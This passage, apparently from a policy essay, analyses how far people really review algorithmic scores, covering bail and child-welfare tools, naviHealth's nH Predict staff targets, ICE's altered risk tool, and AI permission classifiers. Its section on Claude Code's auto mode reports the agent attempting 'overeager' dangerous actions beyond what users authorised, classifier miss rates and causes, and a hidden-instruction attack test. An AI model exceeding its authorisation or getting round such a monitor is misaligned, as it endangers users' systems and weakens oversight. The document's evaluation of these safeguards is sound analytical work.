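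Reviewers may also follow a score because they fear blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because it gave judges some protection from blame if a release went badly. Elections can push judges toward detention instead. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

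Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to disagree with a score, because people get less practice at the parts of a task that software takes over. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the agency bought the tool because it predicts better than the staff. Explanations of the output do not reliably help, and in some of the studies Green cites, they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

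### Why a low override rate proves little

When a clerk agrees with the software 95 times in 100, the low override rate can mean that the clerk defers to the software or that the software works well. Some European guidance still treats constant agreement as a sign that the decision is in effect automated, which can have legal consequences.

Nor does a higher override rate show that reviewers are helping. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and three reviewers each go through all of them:

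| Reviewer | Overrides | Tool's errors corrected | New errors introduced | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Picks cases to override at random | 40 | 2 | 38 | 86 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The careful reviewer and the random one both override the tool in 4% of cases, but the careful reviewer removes most of the errors while the random one adds 36. If a better version of the tool made only 10 errors, a perfect reviewer would override it in 1% of cases. Approval rates for AI agents' actions are ambiguous for the same reason.

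To measure influence instead, we can compare decisions on similar cases:

influence = share acted on with the score − share acted on without it

A score's effect on decisions is best calculated separately for high and low scores. If a score leads staff to investigate 10 more of 100 high-risk families and 10 fewer of 100 low-risk ones, the total number of investigations stays the same, even though at least 20 decisions have changed.

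### Withholding the score at random

The most reliable way to make this comparison is to show reviewers the score in a random subset of cases and hide it in the rest. The two groups of cases should then be otherwise alike, so a clear difference in decisions must come from the score.

*Better Together?* studied 4,681 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it. Access to the score cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, freed them to discuss what had recently changed. In the researchers' simulations, the teams using the tool also did better than the tool alone.

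Another randomised study, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Seeing the score led supervisors to place more of the highest-risk children in foster care and give them more services, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The score influenced decisions more in this county, at least for the highest-risk children, and the results again seem to have been good for children.

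In the best-known court trial of a risk score, which covered 1,891 cases, the judge followed the recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores. But showing the judge the score did not significantly change how often the decisions turned out to be wrong. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyzed such a trial and found that replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse. *Better Together?* points out that the court trial tested only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how others would respond. The *Triage Score* researchers have since run a second court trial, in Utah.

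Transcripts help explain why a score may change so little. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues recorded caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports. A random subset of the teams had access to the score. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they explained it away, for example by saying it gave too much weight to the family's past. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. The tool was new, so these habits may not have lasted.

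Occasionally reviewers go without the score by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose computer system could display a 1-to-20 risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each of one child in one report. They conclude that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some other cases to a less intrusive track, but had no effect on higher-risk reports. These effects faded over time, even though teams seem to have consulted the score more.

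This study is weaker than the randomised ones. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk was the same. That gap is in the opposite direction from the reported effect, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. The usual remedy is to subtract the gap that existed before the launch. The researchers say in the abstract that they did this, but in the limitations section they say that unreliable timestamps made it impossible. They also report fewer investigations of low-risk cases in the abstract but more in another passage. Vaithianathan also led the development of the similar tool in *Better Together?*, and so has a stake in how such tools perform.

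All these comparisons may understate a score's influence, because staff who see the score in some cases can learn what raises it and then also change how they handle cases where they don't see it.

### Comparing cases either side of a threshold

Many tools sort their scores into coloured bands. A report that scores just below a boundary is almost as risky as one just above it, but reviewers see the two in different colours. If decisions change sharply at the boundary, the colour is the likely cause.

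Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports on either side of four such boundaries and found no effect at most of them. Teams investigated more reports and opened more formal inquiries just above the boundary between orange ("high") and red ("very high"), but unexpectedly investigated fewer just above the boundary between "very low" and "low". The county had deliberately not said what to do about each colour, so any team that treated red as an instruction was applying its own rule.

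This design needs no experiment, and an agency can often run it on records it already has. But it detects only the effect of the label on cases close to the line. If staff respond smoothly to the number itself, a score could shape every decision without causing a jump anywhere. Cases on either side of the line must also be similar. Fogliato and colleagues decided against the method for Allegheny County because, given how the score was built, cases just above and below a threshold might differ in important respects.

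### Known errors and the Allegheny glitch

An agency can measure deference more directly by giving reviewers some scores it knows are wrong. It might take closed cases with known outcomes, mix them into the ordinary workload, and count how often reviewers notice the errors. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their agreement with other scores is useful evidence that those scores are right, but if they catch only 5, it is very little evidence. The agency would have to make sure that nobody acted on a planted score.

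Allegheny County accidentally ran a similar test. Its tool went live in August 2016 with a fault that made some database queries return zeros. Fogliato and colleagues later calculated the correct scores for 10,946 referrals up to the end of 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them and too high in 24%, though only 10% were off by more than five points on the 20-point scale.

The tool had some influence on workers' decisions. Among referrals that deserved the high-risk flag, the share that workers "screened in", or sent for investigation, rose from 65% before the launch to 77% after it. Among other referrals, it fell from 61% to 49%. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the change.

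But workers also used their own judgment. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried it, and workers screened those in about as often as the ones where it appeared. When the score shown was too low, they screened in the report more often than they did correctly scored reports with the same true score. After investigators visited, the county was more likely to offer these families services or reopen an old case, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been justified.

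The fault did not affect families at random, and those whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk in ways that workers could see. We therefore can't infer from the study what share of errors workers would catch in general. It does show that they were using other information. They could still open the original records, which were correct, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

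Workers may have deferred to the flag in some cases. It appeared by mistake on 41 referrals, and workers screened these in more often than similar referrals without it, while fewer of them led to services. That is too few cases to settle the matter, but these were the cases in which workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

### Judges who override

Judges often disagree with risk scores, so the main problem in court may be poor overrides rather than too few of them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

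Both the better and the weaker judges in this sample of 62 went beyond the score, but only the better judges used relevant facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating features. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

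In most of the courts studied so far, the score has remained advice, but judges' freedom to reject it has not reliably corrected its errors. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, and they cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. This is compatible with Green's main criticism of judges, which is that they override scores badly. They often detain people whom the tool would release, and in several places they have been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

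These findings come from a few American tools and from courts where judges had real power to overrule the score. They do not apply to a caseworker with a quota or to a parole board that the law bars from hearing a case.

### When review works

Reviewers need the authority to reject a score without being penalized for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. The acting chairman of the humanities endowment was in roughly that position when DOGE rejected his grant recommendations. If an agency requires a written reason for overriding a score, it could also ask for a short reason for agreeing, so that agreeing is not easier.

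Because the tool's influence faded, Haim and Vaithianathan propose that agencies consider investigating every high-scoring report unless the team explains why not. This might make decisions more consistent and would still leave people a choice. But it would make the score the default instead of advice, which is how many of the gates in earlier cases began.

Reviewers also need time, though perhaps not much. Screening teams in the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied had about 15 minutes for each report, which is enough to read a file and discuss it. Faas and colleagues allowed 15 seconds for each answer, which is too short to do either.

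A reviewer also needs information that did not come from the tool. The score in *Better Together?* drew on past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported. In Allegheny County, workers could discount the false zeros because they had the original records. Some researchers have asked people to make a preliminary decision before seeing the score, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

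Extra information helps only if people learn which parts to trust, and for that they need feedback on results. In one laboratory study, volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this was probably because the volunteers found out after each prediction whether they had been right. In studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse. Judges get only partial feedback, because they never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released. Child-protection agencies could give screening teams fuller feedback by telling them what investigators found and by following up some of the reports the teams closed.

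Green would make the agency responsible for this instead of the individual reviewer. Before using a tool, the agency would have to publish evidence that its staff make better decisions with it, and then win public approval. The child-protection experiments suggest that Green was too pessimistic about what reviewers can do. They are also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, but so far such evidence exists for only a few tools.

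## What organisations gain when a monitor becomes a gate

Organisations often have reasons to rely on a score long before anyone has tested whether it improves decisions. nH Predict, a tool for American health insurers, is the best-documented example because reporters, a Senate subcommittee and a court have all sought internal records about its use.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million past patients. The company behind it, naviHealth, manages this kind of care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older and disabled Americans. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of those insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth describes the tool as a guide for planning a patient's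 care and discharge.

### Cheap scores, savings and sales

Once an organisation has a score for every case, using it for a second purpose costs almost nothing, but validating it for that purpose can be expensive. naviHealth's staff already ran nH Predict to plan discharges, so managers could build staff targets on the same prediction without collecting new data. The targets are documented, but the claim that managers chose this measure because it was cheap is only a plausible inference.

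The evidence on savings is more direct. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that UnitedHealthcare tested software that pointed reviewers to the relevant evidence in a request for care and shortened each review by six to ten minutes. CVS, another large insurer, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many cases that the company thought should be denied. In 2022, CVS set aside a plan to require advance approval less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

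Vendors gain too. Credit bureaus found new customers among employers and landlords, and naviHealth found them among insurers. naviHealth's founder, Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, paid $6 million for the small firm that developed the algorithm. He sold naviHealth for $410 million in 2015, and UnitedHealth's purchase valued it at $2.5 billion. Those prices were for the whole business, so they don't show what the algorithm alone was worth. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only", but naviHealth's website advertised the money it saved insurers.

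### Blame for overriding a score

Officials may be blamed more for wrongly overriding a score than for following a wrong one. The formula that sets a threshold from the harm of each error also works for blame. If an official expects 10 units of blame for a mistaken override and 2 for following a mistaken score, overriding carries less expected blame only when the chance that the score is wrong exceeds 10/12, or about 83%. If both mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50%.

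Albright's study of bail judges fits this pattern but does not prove it. Former naviHealth employees described the pressure directly to Casey Ross and Bob Herman, who investigated the company for the health news site STAT in 2023. Their articles are reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The employees said managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date needed retraining. Such staff risked criticism for overriding the prediction even when they were right.

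### Staff targets at naviHealth

A score also gives managers a number to hold staff to. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth wanted case managers to keep patients' nursing home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. In 2023 the company narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay up to about 101 days in total.

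One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a projected stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same projection, their stays would total 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. One patient needing another week of intravenous antibiotics would put the group over that margin unless others left early.

This target would be hard to meet honestly even if the tool were accurate. Suppose the projections are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The average stay for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of 8/√27, or about 1.5 days, which is 9% of the projected 17. A case manager who never tried to shorten a stay would exceed the 1% margin about 46% of the time by chance. To meet the target reliably, staff would have to make stays fit the projections, which would then look accurate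 regardless of what the patients had needed.

naviHealth told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, where chance differences would mostly cancel out, and was one of several measures of performance. It said that missing the target only prompted a closer look at the reasons. But the documents listed the target among an individual case manager's goals, and a staff presentation tracked case managers against it month by month. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including this one, and for missing deadlines for paperwork.

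Several former employees found the tool itself helpful. Nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather recover at home. In a 2022 paper, executives from UnitedHealth's Optum division reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care. That figure doesn't show how much of the care naviHealth cut was unnecessary. Past stays are also a poor measure of need, because some patients in the database may have left when their money ran out.

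### The insurer's reply

In a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only the 122 or so medical directors, who are physicians, can deny it. The company says these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the prediction.

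The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, is evidence against that account, at least for 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days, and another insurer that used naviHealth stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the projection to argue that she no longer qualified for coverage. Walter could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

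The tool can also affect coverage without a doctor looking at its output. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use the prediction to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay, though it says the schedule depends on their clinical judgement. A patient whose first review falls on day 17 can lose coverage a week before an identical patient whose first review falls on day 24. Measuring the full effect would require something like the child-protection experiments. STAT found that naviHealth had published no study of how well the tool worked in practice.

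### What the Senate found

The Senate staff collected figures on how often UnitedHealthcare refused requests for advance approval, including requests for post-acute care, the care that patients need after leaving hospital:

| Type of care requested | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

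The last row is why regulators could miss the change. Insurers had to report only their overall refusal rate, and that barely moved.

These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the refusals. They count refusals before a stay begins, while the staff targets concerned how long stays lasted. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing several other kinds of automation in the same years. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023, which implies that they had used it before. It also says medical directors never relied on the tool to refuse those approvals. The Senate staff found a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator completed nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a hospital patient. UnitedHealthcare replied that the document was wrong if it suggested the tool decided admissions.

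The evidence is clearer for one of those other tools, a model for sorting requests. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that the model had led to faster reviews and more refusals in testing. The minutes attributed the extra refusals to evidence the original reviewers had missed, so the model may have made reviews more accurate. The committee tentatively approved it the following month. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that clinicians still made the refusals.

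UnitedHealthcare thus had a body that could approve or reject a new tool, but often nobody has the job of approving a new use for an existing tool. No published record shows who at naviHealth decided that a discharge estimate was suitable as a staff target, or whether anyone assessed the risk to patients. The company told STAT that it did not know its own denial rates. It is reasonable to infer that nobody was responsible for checking the change, but documents that are not yet public could show otherwise.

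### The advisory label in court

Calling a tool advisory can keep it outside rules that apply to decisions. Since 2024, Medicare has barred insurers from ending nursing home coverage based only on a predicted length of stay. An insurer that uses the prediction only for planning complies with that rule, and EU law has a comparable exemption for some preparatory tools. UnitedHealth has relied on the distinction between advising and deciding in its defence, but we can only infer whether that is why it described the tool as a guide.

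The lawsuit began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation after he broke his leg and ankle. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's own documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can therefore consider whether the company kept that promise, and doesn't need to decide how much care each patient deserved.

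In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records about how nH Predict was developed and used, how the company evaluated and paid coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board had discussed (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company did not have to disclose the tool's data or source code. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage until later in the case.

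*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they were promised. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add the defence that federal regulators had approved its prices, postponed a deadline for expert evidence, and asked both sides to propose other new dates, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). Under the earlier timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case would be ready for trial in December 2027. In a parallel suit against Humana, which also used naviHealth, the two sides will argue over class status until April 2027 under the *Scheduling Order* (2026).

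### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

Officials can also change a tool's recommendations to suit a policy while the tool still looks technical. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. It rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and at first it could recommend either detention or release. In *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home* (2018), Mica Rosenberg and Reade Levinson of Reuters reported that in 2017 ICE had removed the option to recommend release, to match the new administration's policy. Officers could still override the software and release someone.

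A risk rating loses much of its influence if a low rating can no longer produce a recommendation to release. The policy now determined the recommendation, but officers still received it from a system whose name and ratings suggested an assessment of the individual. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person also had to depart from the recommendation, which may have exposed the officer to more blame if the person disappeared, though the reporting does not measure this.

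The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained figures showing that ICE's New York office released about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% over the following two years. The administration wanted more detention anyway, so the altered software cannot explain the whole drop. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the office's practice of detaining nearly everyone.

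### What pushes the other way

Lawsuits have worked when a court or a settlement changed the practice for everyone affected, as with Robodebt and SafeRent, but both changes came years after the first complaints. The threat of liability deters an organisation less when it can save money in the meantime and argue later about whether its tool made the decision.

Individual appeals have put less pressure on insurers. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so only about a tenth of all refusals were reversed. The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict also comes from the share of appeals that succeeded, so it may mislead in the same way as the MiDAS figure based on appeals.

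A nursing home patient may also have to win several appeals. If the chance of winning each one is 80%, the chance of winning three in a row is only about 51%. Gloria Bent defeated two attempts to end her husband's coverage and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. One former case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. Lynch said her supervisor treated a high number of appeals as a problem with her performance.

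Bad publicity may have had more effect. naviHealth stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals around the time the Senate inquiry began, two months after STAT's first article. In November 2023 it dropped separate rules that had prevented front-line staff from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. The company says this followed an internal review and had nothing to do with government scrutiny. The timing is some evidence that scrutiny played a part, but not proof. The wider dispute continues, and senators have since pressed the insurers again, citing two inspector general reports on refusals.

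naviHealth's staff could object on professional grounds, but they lacked the power to prevail. In 2021 employees complained internally that the company was cutting off patients who still needed daily infusions. A supervisor replied that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. Some employees later took their objections to reporters.

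## Automated checks that approve AI agents' actions and users' access

naviHealth called its prediction a guide even while managers measured staff against it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, was more open about handing a decision to software. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs programs on a user's computer, and it used to ask for permission before it ran most commands or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier, here a second AI model, gives or refuses permission instead.

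The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without the classifier's approval. The classifier decides on most other actions, such as sending data to another server or deleting files elsewhere. Inside Anthropic, for example, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full control of the account. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

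Auto mode was a gate from its first day, and Anthropic announced it as one, so it isn't function creep in Koops's sense. The number of people it applied to changed over the next seven months.

### From option to default

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, introduced auto mode as an optional research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from the same month, said it was mainly for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks and was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

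On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. On 22 October the company added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three plans within a week. By 12 November Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). One exception was the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which still started with manual approval.

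Anthropic's advice changed less than its default setting. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live production systems, and its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when his work affects other teams. Users who accept the default, including those who never read the advice, get the same check for both kinds of work.

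Under the testing standards, the move to other apps would count as a new use that needs its own evidence. Anthropic notes that its published data cover only Claude Code, whose users are often programmers who can recognise a dangerous command. The company used its findings to improve auto mode across its products, but the announcement gives no error rates for the other apps.

### How often the classifier errs

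The March post reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude attempted something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overeager actions that an employee refused or that came to light afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

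In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier would treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic could have missed fewer overeager actions by relying only on the classifier's quick first check, which misses just 6.6% of them. But that check also blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions, so a slower second check reviews the blocks and lifts most of them. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second check removes about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. A needless block usually just means the agent has to try again, so the second check is worthwhile if the dangerous action deletes a scratch file, but probably not if it deletes a customer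 database. Organisations can add their own rules, but Anthropic sets the starting balance between needless blocks and missed actions for everyone.

### The habitual clicker and the careful reviewer

Anthropic wrote in March that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode is compared with. The company called auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. By August it was instead asking whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

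Users approved 93% of permission requests according to the March post, and 97% according to the August one. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that people are inattentive, but other figures suggest that many users had given up on the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval but only 3% of individual requests, so they may pay more attention to one substantial question than to many small ones.

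To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission request. (Approving it did nothing.) Anthropic published the totals and the two cases of disagreement, and the other figures below follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
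|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Keeping the testers as a second check on the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

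The experiment may understate how well people catch dangerous commands, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, so readers can compare the two only on the dangerous commands they missed.

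The result is strong evidence against asking an ordinary user to approve every command. It provides little evidence about careful reviewers, the comparison that worried Anthropic in March. For example, a company could have an engineer approve each plan and then check only the few actions that touch production systems. Anthropic has not published a comparison between auto mode and this kind of arrangement.

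### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which the announcement does not include. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 of them involved serious harm and were all flagged. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally harmful. Auto mode was also optional then, so the people who chose it may have had different skills from other users or used it for different work.

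Outside firms ran some of the other tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make the agent act against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result in that test.

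Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. An agent that works for hours without interruption is a more attractive product, and the company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with. On the other hand, Anthropic would lose customers if the classifier let agents destroy their data, and it published the 17% figure itself. Still, it benefits from the default and chose the comparison used to justify it. Rivals have sometimes been more cautious. Hall, of the technology site 9to5Mac, notes that OpenAI at one point withheld a similar mode from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution.

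### Classifiers that restrict users

AI companies also use classifiers to decide what their customers may do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A user whose harmless question triggers this switch still gets an answer, so the mistake does less harm than a refusal would. The mistake is also harder to notice unless the company tells the user about the switch, because a weaker answer looks much like an ordinary one.

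Estimated age can also determine what information users get, whatever their reason for asking. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would limit the practical information about weapons it gives to users it predicts are under 18. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's post as saying the limits will apply "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent". Chen's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026) likewise reports that they cover questions that appear harmless.

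Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the age estimate correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, the limits would apply to 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people restricted would be adults. Restricting that many adults is easier to defend when the limits cover weapons information than it would be if the company closed their accounts. The company has not committed to publishing the estimate's real error rates.

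The October announcement also said that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end chats that fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several ended chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat does a user little harm, but if OpenAI pauses accounts after a set number of ended chats, each false alarm brings an innocent user closer to a pause. A novelist working on a crime story might trigger several false alarms for the same reason.

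Bans have involved more human judgement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a process that starts with an automated flag. Trained staff then read the conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

How well this works depends partly on staffing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

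### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the systems had flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against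 it.

The classifier therefore worked as OpenAI intended. People made the decision that mattered, and the problem, at least in hindsight, was the threshold they used. The ban also achieved little by itself, because the suspect had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account if the company found it today. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

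A company has a strong reason to lower its threshold for referring users to the police, because a massacre that follows a missed referral gets wide attention, while few people hear about a needless police visit. Lowering the threshold may well be right. If missing a planned attack is 99 times as bad as reporting a harmless person, the threshold formula justifies a referral whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. Of 200 cases exactly at that threshold, only about two would involve a real attacker.

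The formula works only if mistaken referrals do little harm, and that depends on the police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of two cases that OpenAI cited as evidence that its referrals help. The company passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. Investigators accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt. The referral may have saved the child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the mistake did the man far more harm than an awkward police visit would have.

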